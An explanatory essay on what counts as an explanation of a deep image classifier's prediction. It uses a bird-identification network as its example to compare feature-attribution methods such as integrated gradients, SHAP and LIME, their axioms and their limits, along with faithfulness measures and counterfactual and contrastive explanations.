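# What counts as an explanation of a deep supervised model's prediction, beyond feature attribution

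## What there is to explain in a trained model's prediction

A supervised model is a function, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns a label or a number to new inputs. Hospitals use such models to read scans, lenders to score applicants, and birdwatchers to identify birds in photographs. Many image classifiers are deep neural networks, which turn a picture into a label through many layers of arithmetic. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain why such models give the answers they do. It usually produces a feature attribution, which is a list of scores, one for each component of the input. Researchers interpret each score as that component's contribution to the prediction. Whether these scores explain anything is disputed, partly because people who ask for an explanation are often asking about different things.

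In *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022) showed an expert birder a photograph of a small grayish songbird. The birder called it a Bell's vireo and circled the parts of the bird that led to that name. Suppose a deep network, given the same photograph, also outputs "Bell's vireo".

### From photograph to label

Networks that do this are in everyday use, for example in Merlin, an app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. Volunteers drew boxes around the birds in hundreds of thousands of photographs and named the species in each box, and researchers then trained a network on the results, according to a speaker in Cornell Lab's *Bird ID Trivia*. The volunteers eventually drew more than 2 million boxes, according to Macaulay Library's *MerlinVision*, and the number of species the tool could recognise rose from 400 to over 8,000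 in two years. Given a new photograph, the model draws a box around every bird it can find and attaches a species and a score to each box. eBird's *Merlin Photo ID in Manage Media* warns users that the tool makes mistakes.

What the network receives is a grid of numbers. The wildlife website A-Z Animals gives Merlin's working size as 224 by 224 pixels, which at three colour values per pixel comes to 150,528 numbers. Call that list x. The network is a function f(x; θ), where θ stands for all its adjustable numbers, or weights; lecture notes from the University of Cambridge put these in the millions. The function returns one score for each species k, and the label is the species with the highest score:

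ŷ = arg max_k f_k(x; θ)

Training searches for a good θ, starting from random weights. The computer runs labelled photographs through the network and calculates a loss, a number that is high when the correct species gets a low score. It then works out in which direction a small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. The Cambridge notes evaluate the result by counting its mistakes on a holdout set of photographs that were not used in training. The network receives only pixels and species names, with no labels for eye rings or bills, and it ends up relying on whatever lowered the loss.

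The layers themselves are simple. In the convolutional networks common in image work, as Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, set them out, one layer computes

A′ = maxpool(max(A ∗ K + b, 0))

Here A is the previous layer's output or, for the first layer, the photograph. K is a filter, a small grid of learned weights. The layer slides K across A, multiplying and adding at each position, then adds a constant b and replaces every negative result with zero. Max-pooling, which some layers omit, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. After enough of these layers, the network outputs a score for "Bell's vireo".

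Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every one of these numbers. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) argues that they are still hard to understand because there are far too many calculations for a person to follow and the calculations have no readily understandable meaning. Birders, for example, have no word for what a single weight in the ninth layer does. Labelling parts of the network afterwards is of limited help. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) observes that removing the neuron that supposedly represents wings in a bird classifier changes its predictions only marginally, if at all. One reason it gives is that common training techniques penalise a network for relying on single neurons, which spreads the work across many of them. A full printout of the arithmetic behind the vireo label would therefore be accurate but would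 not help the person who asked understand the prediction.

### Four questions about one label

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and what is offered to explain it the explanans. Freiesleben and König add a third element, the link between the two, which is usually causal, meaning that the explanans has to make a difference to the explanandum. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) gives the standard example from image work, in which the explanandum is a network's classification of a picture and the explanans is a heatmap, an attribution drawn as colours over the pixels. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim required an explanans to have empirical content and be testable, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this requirement to neural networks. An account of the vireo label explains nothing if no observation could count against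 it.

Much confusion comes from not stating what is being explained. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, looked at how researchers collect explanations from people and found that "why is this input assigned this label?" is too open-ended to ask anyone. Researchers ask narrower questions instead, and these differ. One team asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see a film, while another asked for all the words in a review that reflect a sentiment. Someone who asks "why?" about the vireo may want to know why the network gave this output, why the label is correct, why training produced a network that behaves this way, or what would have changed the output.

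The answer to "Why did the network give this output?" depends on facts about the network, which may show that the prediction had a poor basis. Suppose a photograph shows mesquite twigs behind the bird, and the network's score for "Bell's vireo" depends mostly on them. All About Birds' *Bell's Vireo Similar Species Comparison* lists mesquite among the species' habitats, whereas the similar gray vireo lives in desert scrub and pinyon-juniper woodland, so vegetation alone might separate many of the training photographs. The correct answer is then "because of the twigs", even though they are not part of the bird.

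*Why is the label correct?* Here the explanandum is the bird's species, and the network is irrelevant. According to All About Birds' *Gray Vireo Similar Species Comparison*, a Bell's vireo has a partial eye ring crossed by a faint dark line and a smaller bill than a gray vireo, whose ring is complete. eBird adds the long tail, which the bird often cocks and flips. The truth of such claims depends on the birds, and experts can get them wrong. The birder interviewed by Pazzani and colleagues seems, from the transcript, to have said that the gray vireo has a broken ring too. If the label is wrong, the question of why it is correct has no answer, but something still caused the network to produce it. Freiesleben and König call good reasons for a decision its justification and reserve "explanation" for the actual reasons.

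An explanation of why training produced a network that behaves this way will mention the training photographs, the loss, and sometimes chance. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same data, differing only in their random starting weights, and made a heatmap from each for the same photograph of a bird. Birdwatchers use two field marks to tell that species from similar ones, and each heatmap highlighted only one of them. Pazzani and colleagues conclude that a deep network finds one sufficient way to separate the classes and may ignore the rest. This is a single example, and it relies on the heatmaps being accurate, but it shows how two networks could both predict "Bell's vireo" for different reasons, with nothing in the photograph to account for the difference. Ras and colleagues treat explanations of training as a separate category, useful mainly to people deciding how much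 labelled data to gather or which kind of model to build.

*What would have changed the output?* Here the explanation compares the actual photograph with a hypothetical one. Buijsman describes a counterfactual explanation as identifying the minimal change to the input that leads to a different output, where "minimal" depends on the chosen measure of distance. If distance means the number of body parts repainted, the answer might be that closing the gap in the eye ring changes the label to "gray vireo". If it means the total change in pixel values, the answer might be a faint speckle over the whole picture that no birder would notice.

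This last question can have a different answer from the question of why the network gave its output, although *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) puts the two in a single item on its list of what people want to know. Suppose the eye ring and the wingbar are each enough for a network to output "Bell's vireo". Painting out only one of them would not change the output, but any decent account of why the network gave it would mention both.

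### One prediction or the whole model

Apart from the question about training, all of this has concerned one photograph. An explanation of a single prediction is called local, and an explanation of the model's behaviour across all its inputs is called global. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) write a local explanation as E(f, x), because it depends on both the model f and the input x, and a global one as E(f). For example, a set of if-then rules that approximates the bird network on every photograph would be global, while a simple formula that approximates it only on photographs very similar to this one would be local.

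Subhash and colleagues warn that users often assume a local explanation, which covers one input, also holds for similar-looking inputs, though nothing guarantees that it does. The network might use the eye ring in one photograph and the tail in the next, where a leaf hides the head. Freiesleben and König point out that a global summary of average behaviour can be so broad that it hides bad behaviour in particular cases. An average over ten thousand species, for example, would probably hide the fact that the network recognises one vireo by the twigs around it.

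### Accurate and convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the now-standard definitions of two ways an explanation can be good. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. For the network that relies on twigs, "because of the broken eye ring" is plausible but unfaithful, whereas "because of the twigs" is faithful, though a birder would find it absurd as a reason for the name. A faithful explanation can also be wrong about birds, since Oana-Maria Camburu's definition, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), explicitly separates faithfulness from giving the correct argument for the task.

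Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a second program, trained on explanations people wrote, can easily produce a sentence for each prediction that sounds right but need not reflect the model's reasoning. They think this can do harm, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Checking whether explanations improve users' performance doesn't detect the problem. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misreports what the model did.

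*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods that use explanations to guide image classifiers and found that making explanations more plausible did not reliably make them more faithful. One method could make a model rely less on a misleading shortcut in the data while its explanations scored worse on faithfulness.

The definition of faithfulness leaves open what counts as reflecting a reasoning process, and two common measures of it can disagree about which explanation is better. Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when only the part of the input that the explanation picks out is kept, and a smaller fall is better. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when that part is deleted, and a larger fall is better. In an invented example, the network gives "Bell's vireo" a probability of 0.9 on the full photograph. The probability falls to 0.6 when everything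 except the eye ring is blanked out and to 0.4 when everything except the wingbar is, so the eye ring is the better explanation on sufficiency. It falls to 0.8 when only the eye ring is blanked out and to 0.6 when only the wingbar is, so the wingbar is the better explanation on comprehensiveness.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, consider these two measures and a third, which tests how well attributions predict changes in the score. They prove that any one of the three can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the other two. In their view, the measures share an incompletely specified concept, and the explanation's purpose has to justify how one completes it. That purpose may be legal, as when a US lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons on which the decision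 actually rested. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to use leaves something out.

People hold six competing views about what an explanation of the vireo label must contain. It might have to divide credit among the pixels, state what would have changed the label, describe the computation inside the network, connect the label to what people already know about birds, draw an analogy with other cases, or make the label understandable to the particular person asking. Defenders of these views disagree about whether attributions show what a model has learned, whether explanations help people predict a model's behavior and catch its errors, and whether an explanation must give the actual reasons for the model's prediction.

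## Dividing credit among input features

The most common view is that explaining a prediction means dividing the credit for it among the input's features, such as the pixels of the vireo photograph. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. An attribution therefore needs a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. For photographs, they use an all-black image.

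Defenders of attribution can point out that it works on any model. Some methods need only a model's outputs, so one procedure covers neural networks, forests of decision trees and lenders' scoring formulas. The answers are also precise enough to be summed across features. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%. The main argument, though, is the mathematical result that almost every way of dividing credit lacks at least one of a few properties that any fair division should have, so nobody has to choose a method by which heatmap looks best.

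### How the methods compute their scores

In a linear model, each feature contributes its weight times its value. If a lender's score is 2 × income − 3 × debt, an applicant's debt contributes −3 times its amount. A deep network has no fixed weight for each feature, but its gradient gives a slope for each one, ∂f/∂x_i, which measures how quickly the score f rises as feature i increases slightly from its actual value. The plain gradient method uses these slopes as the attribution, and a common variant multiplies each slope by the feature's value. A single backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all the features.

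The gradient at a single point can be a misleading measure of a feature's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network, f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the feature gets no credit, even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

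IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

For a photograph, the computer starts with a black image and brightens it in small equal steps until it matches the photograph. It averages each pixel's gradient across the steps and multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's actual value and black. In the one-feature example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 1/2, so the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full change in output. Between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. Users can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′), which it should equal.

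Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Imagine the players arriving one at a time in random order. Each player's share is the amount by which the winnings rise when that player arrives, averaged over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players and call the result SHAP. If v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and d is the number of features, then feature i receives

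φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. Most models cannot run with features missing, so Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the output one would expect on average, knowing only the features in S. The exact sum needs 2^d values of v, which is over a million for 20 features, so in practice programs sample some of the sets.

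Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a statistical route with a method called LIME, which approximates the network's behaviour around one photograph with a simple formula. The program divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes thousands of copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the network on every copy. It then looks for the linear formula g that minimises

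Σ_z π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches remain in it. The weight π_x(z) shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original, and Ω(g) limits how many patches the formula may use (ten, in the paper's image example). The coefficients of g are the attribution. In 2016, computing it for one prediction by Google's Inception network took about ten minutes. The method cannot explain some behaviour. For example, greying out patches will not reveal that a model labels pictures "retro" because of their overall sepia tone.

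LIME and SHAP are closer than they look. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression produces exactly the Shapley values if one drops Ω and weights each copy by

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where k is the number of its d patches that survive and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k patches out of d. They regard LIME's own weights as a rule of thumb that can lead to odd results.

### Axioms that narrow the choice

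Deletion tests such as comprehensiveness may not show which attribution method is best. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that altering pixels may lower the score simply because the network never saw such unnatural pictures in training. They could not think of a test that separated the model's faults from the attribution method's, so they turned to axioms that every acceptable method should satisfy.

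Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. Sensitivity means that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. It also means that any feature the function does not depend on must get a score of zero. Linearity concerns models that combine other models. For example, if a bird identifier averages the outputs of two networks, each pixel's score should be the average of its scores for the two networks. Symmetry means that features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores.

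Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input must receive the same attributions, even if their internal computations differ. Otherwise, the scores may carry information about the network's architecture, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as the one-feature network shows, while integrated gradients satisfy all of these axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues also use a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which implies that only methods that accumulate gradients along paths from the baseline to the input satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and zero scores for irrelevant features. Among methods that use a single path, only integrated gradients, which follow a straight line,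 respect symmetry.

Lundberg and Lee claimed a similar result for SHAP. They wrote that only Shapley values satisfy completeness, zero scores for missing features, and consistency, and that symmetry is redundant. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, that feature's score must not fall. Van Batenburg (2025) disproved their claim with a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. For instance, a rule that always adds features in the same order and credits each with the change it brings is complete and consistent, yet it can give interchangeable features different scores. The thesis also proves that the theorem holds if symmetry is restored as a separate axiom, so defenders of SHAP need to change very little.

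A more serious concern for proponents of the axioms is that more than one method can satisfy them. Shapley values are averages over many paths, each of which switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that such averages can satisfy the same axioms as integrated gradients. But the two methods can disagree. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole increase to x₁, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ everywhere after the baseline on the straight line to the input. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The axioms therefore support attribution in general better than they support any particular set of scores.

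### The same scores for AND and OR

Suppose a bird identifier has only two features: x is 1 if the eye ring is visible, and y is 1 if the wingbar is visible. Both are 1 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. One version of the identifier uses the AND rule, so it outputs 1, for "Bell's vireo", only if both marks are visible. Another uses OR, so either mark is enough. Both versions output 1 for the photograph and 0 for the baseline.

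A mark's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the marks can be added. Under AND, the first mark added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Under OR, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each mark comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is 1/2 under both rules.

Integrated gradients require smooth functions, so we can use xy for AND and x + y − xy for OR, which give the same outputs when the features are 0 or 1. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal α, which goes from 0 to 1. The gradient of xy with respect to x is y, which equals α on this line and averages 1/2. The gradient of x + y − xy with respect to x is 1 − y, which equals 1 − α and also averages 1/2. The gradients with respect to y have the same averages.

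The plain gradient at (1, 1) separates the rules, giving (1, 1) for AND and (0, 0) for OR. But it divides credit poorly, because the output rose by 1 while the scores add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR. The zeros for OR mean only that a slight change to one mark has no effect while the other is fully visible, not that neither mark mattered.

LIME's scores depend on how it weights the combinations of marks. If all four combinations have equal weight, a linear fit with a constant term gives each mark 1/2 under both AND and OR. If the weight halves for each mark removed, each mark scores 2/3 under AND and 1/3 under OR.

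| Method | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Integrated gradients | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| LIME, equal weights | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| LIME, weight halves per missing mark | (2/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 1/3) |

Two different rules can therefore receive the same attribution. The output rises by 1 in both cases and the marks are interchangeable, so any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry, the axioms used to argue for Shapley values and integrated gradients, must give each mark 1/2. The difference between the rules matters to the person asking, because painting out the eye ring alone would change the label under AND but not under OR. A counterfactual explanation would reveal this. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

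One reply is to compute attributions from more than one baseline. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through xy at the input (1, 1) with the baseline moved to (1, 0). Integrated gradients then give (0, 1), since only the second feature changes. The same baseline gives (0, 0) for x + y − xy, whose output was already 1. Someone who saw the scores for both baselines could tell the rules apart, although with many features there are far too many baselines to try.

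Another reply is to score interactions as well. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) split each feature's score into a part due to that feature alone and parts that depend on each of the other features. For Shapley values, their formula splits the eye ring's 1/2 into 0 + 1/2 under AND, because the ring has no effect alone. Under OR, the split is 1 − 1/2, because the ring alone would have been enough and the wingbar makes it partly redundant.

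In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested attribution methods on artificial datasets built from AND and OR gates and found that scores for pairs of inputs helped distinguish the logical relations. Scoring pairs makes an explanation much longer, since a hundred patches form 4,950 pairs. A rule that involves three marks at once is also hard to express in pairs.

### The watermark on the horse pictures

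Confusing AND with OR does less harm when the question is only which part of a picture a model relies on. The best-known success of attribution answered such a question. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was an older type of model that uses image statistics called Fisher vectors. Both were accurate on categories such as horses, cars and trains.

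The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model, splitting it at each layer among the parts that contributed. For a horse picture, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector model's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a photographer's watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a watermark. When the researchers cut it out, the Fisher vector model's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, its label changed from "car" to "horse".

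Cutting out the watermark left the deep network's score almost unchanged, but changing the padding around some aeroplane pictures had a strong effect on its output. Software had added this padding, mostly plain blue, to make the photographs square, and the heatmaps showed high scores along those borders. The researchers missed this flaw when they looked through the heatmaps by eye, and found it only after a computer had grouped heatmaps with similar patterns. Sundararajan and colleagues had already found a different kind of fault in a chemistry network. Several atoms in a molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours, because of the way the architecture combined information about atoms and bonds.

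The watermark case is persuasive mainly because the researchers edited the pictures after making the heatmap and found that the mark changed the label. That finding holds even if the heatmap is unreliable. The axioms had little to do with it, since Sundararajan and colleagues show that layer-wise relevance propagation violates one of them, implementation invariance. One success also doesn't establish that heatmaps are reliable in general. Sarpong and Commey cite a test in which one popular method produced similar-looking heatmaps even after random numbers had replaced the network's weights.

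### Firmer foundations and narrower claims

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the usual axioms for attribution are too restrictive. They prove that any method satisfying completeness, linearity, zero scores for irrelevant features and a continuity condition must give scores close to the gradient multiplied by each feature's distance from the baseline. For a linear model, the match is exact. For other models, the difference the theorem allows depends on the function's curvature and grows with the number of features, so it can be large for a photograph with 150,528 pixel values.

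They therefore keep linearity, require that small changes to a model produce small changes in its scores, and give up the rest. Their starting point is a function so simple that the right scores seem obvious, one that outputs 1 when the input falls inside a box and 0 otherwise. With two features that each range from 0 to 1, a feature that lies within its side of the box gets a score equal to the length of the other side. If the box is narrow in x and wide in y, most of the credit goes to x, since almost any value of y would have done. Sums of many small boxes approximate any continuous function, so adding up the boxes' scores gives an attribution for the whole model. The score for x comes to

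∫₀¹ f(x, y) dy

which is the average output when x keeps its actual value and y varies over its full range.

For the smooth versions of the two bird rules, this formula gives (1/2, 1/2) for AND and (1, 1) for OR, so it distinguishes them. But a model that ignores its input and always outputs 1/2 would also get (1/2, 1/2), because the method no longer guarantees zero scores for irrelevant features. The box scores are also a choice. Taimeskhanov and Garreau make this choice easier to see by recovering several existing methods from different box scores, but the user still has to make it.

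In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways in which the model might plausibly behave. Gradients are uninformative to someone who knows only that the model is a differentiable function, because a sufficiently flexible function can have any slope at one point and still do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP is likewise uninformative about decision trees in general. Both methods become informative when the user can assume a simpler model, such as a function with low gradients and curvature or a tree of limited depth. To be informative about a deep network, attribution scores therefore need an assumption about how simple the network is, which the scores themselves do not provide.

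In a survey drawing on 105 works, Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They trace the differences between methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to follow from that baseline, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through a network's layers.

There is more than one way to remove a feature from an input. Suppose eye rings and wingbars usually occur together in the training photographs. One way to remove the wingbar is to substitute values drawn without regard to the eye ring, but this tests the network on birds unlike any it has seen. Another is to substitute values typical of birds with this eye ring, but then one mark can get credit for its association with the other. The first procedure is suited to debugging the network, and the second to learning what a mark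 predicts in the data. They agree only if the marks are independent. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct until one has settled such choices, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

### What a reader learns from the scores

A successful attribution shows how much each part of the input raised or lowered the model's score. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. The attribution scores were concentrated on a few small spots, positive around the edges and negative inside, which suggests that the network was responding to the spots' boundaries. The researchers identified the spots by comparing them with lesions that a person had marked on the original photograph. The scores alone do not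 show that the spots are lesions or why a lesion's edge should indicate more severe disease.

When the input is text, the features are readable words, but a list of important words doesn't explain why the model relies on them. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The reason was in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". Ribeiro and colleagues expect users to judge such lists using their own knowledge of the subject.

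Sarpong and Commey therefore treat attribution as one narrow part of explanation. A heatmap that is bright around the vireo's eye could mean the network responded to the colour of the eye ring, its shape or the faint dark line that breaks it. Even a birder who guessed the right feature would still need to know from another source that the gray vireo's ring is complete.

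## Saying what would have changed the prediction

Another view is that an explanation should state what made the difference to the prediction. Researchers tested the watermark from the horse pictures this way, by pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari. Anyone who can run the model can check such an explanation by running the model on the altered input, and nobody has to choose a rule for dividing credit. People can also act on this kind of explanation. A rejected loan applicant learns more from "£15,000 more income would have been enough" than from a score for each line of the application form.

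### Interventions and contrasts

The philosopher James Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that an explanation has to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. One of his examples is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. At distance r from a wire that carries charge q per unit of length, the field is

E = q / (2πε₀r)

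where ε₀ is a constant. The formula gives the field at one point, but it also shows that doubling the charge would double the field and that doubling the distance would halve it. The derivation shows what makes no difference too, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

Some what-if statements are true without explaining anything. A fall in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and brings on a storm, so in a sense no storm would have come if the reading had stayed high. But the reading does not explain the storm. Woodward therefore counts only changes that come from an intervention. An intervention on X is the sole source of the change in X, affects Y only through X if it affects Y at all, and is not correlated with Y's other causes. Turning the barometer's needle by hand is such an intervention, and it does not affect the weather. Roughly, X explains Y if intervening on X would change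 Y.

A programmer can easily intervene on a model's input by changing one number in a loan application, leaving the others alone and running the model again. Interventions inside a network are harder to get right. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, examined experiments that altered a text classifier's attention weights, which control how much the network draws on each word. They concluded that these experiments were not interventions in Woodward's sense, because the experimenters did not hold the other relevant parts of the network constant.

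In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton observes that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?" and calls the "that" a foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why India had a famine and other countries did not. On his account, the explanation is a cause of the actual outcome that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, a late effect of syphilis, only if Jones never had syphilis. Similarly, a broken eye ring could explain why a network predicted "Bell's vireo" rather than "gray vireo", but not why it predicted "Bell's vireo" rather than another species with a broken ring.

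Lipton suggests that Jones is a stand-in. People would like to compare Smith as he is with Smith as he would have been without the disease, but they can't observe the latter. This comparison is possible with a trained model, because a computer can run the model on the same photograph with one thing changed.

### Searching for the nearest different input

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the idea into a procedure. Their example is an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, does not get a loan, and would have got it with £45,000. To find such a figure, the computer reverses the usual roles in training. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for the x′ that solves

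arg min_x′ max_λ λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, y′ is the output the applicant wanted, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and the second penalises distance from x. The computer finds the best x′ for some value of λ, raises λ, and repeats the search until the output is close enough to y′. Searches from different random starting points can produce different values of x′.

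Much depends on the distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies across the data. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

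They tried several distances on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. One Black student had a grade-point average of 3.3, an LSAT score of 28 and a predicted grade well below the mean. They asked what would have brought the prediction up to the mean, allowing race to take only the two values in the data. With plain squared distance, the answer raised the grade-point average to 5.3, on a scale that normally stops at 4. With the recommended distance, the grade-point average stayed at 3.3 and the LSAT score rose to 33.5.

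Both answers also changed the student's race to white, which shows that the prediction depended on race. The answers for white students left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this does not show that race was irrelevant to the predictions for those students, because a counterfactual explanation includes only some of the features an output depends on.

### Heatmaps that compare two labels

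The simplest way to show a contrast on the original photograph is also with a heatmap, one that attributes the difference between two species' scores instead of a single score. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy linearity, so the result is one species' heatmap minus the other's. Suppose the vireo's grayish breast adds 0.5 to the scores for both Bell's vireo and gray vireo, while the eye ring adds 0.4 to the first and 0.1 to the second. An ordinary heatmap for "Bell's vireo" is brightest on the breast. In the contrastive heatmap, the breast gets 0 and the eye ring 0.3.

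In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) classify heatmaps by the question each one answers. A pointwise heatmap answers "Why husky?" and a contrastive one answers "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" Either kind can concern a single class or a group of classes, as in "Why dog?" Users who do not know which question a heatmap answers may misread it. For instance, fur texture might separate huskies from shih-tzus but have nothing to do with why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

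Most tests of heatmaps track only the score of the predicted class, so Elisha and colleagues devised four that cover groups of classes and contrasts between classes. One starts from a heatmap of the pixels that favour a rival class over the predicted one. It blacks out those pixels in steps and measures how far the predicted class then leads the rival. On a standard network and photo collection, integrated gradients scored 13.5, the lowest of five methods, and iterated integrated attributions scored 25.1, the highest. Three of the four researchers had helped to develop the winning method. The test also relies on unnatural pictures, although the researchers report similar trends when they used blur or noise instead of black.

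A contrastive heatmap is still an attribution, and it does not remove the problem with AND and OR. If the bird identifier has only two labels and the rival's score is 1 − f, the difference between the scores is 2f − 1. Each mark then gets 1 under both AND and OR, instead of 1/2.

### Sufficient sets and change sets

Logic-based methods do separate the two rules. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) distinguishes the question of why a model gave a label from the question of why it did not give another. The answer to the first is a sufficient set, a minimal set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. The answer to the second is a minimal set of features that someone could alter to get a different label, or a change set for short. For an input x with label c:

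- S is sufficient if every input that agrees with x on the features in S has label c.
- C allows a change if some input that agrees with x on all the features outside C has a label other than c.

In both cases, a set of features counts only if no smaller set within it would suffice, which excludes irrelevant features. Woodward mentions a well-known example of irrelevance, in which a man's taking birth control pills guarantees that he will not become pregnant but does not explain why he doesn't.

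When the eye ring and the wingbar are both visible, how the label can be changed depends on the model's rule. If the model assigns the label only when it sees both marks (AND), hiding either one changes the label. If either mark is enough (OR), both must be hidden to change it.

| Rule | Sufficient sets | Change sets |
|---|---|---|
| AND | {eye ring, wingbar} | {eye ring}, {wingbar} |
| OR | {eye ring}, {wingbar} | {eye ring, wingbar} |

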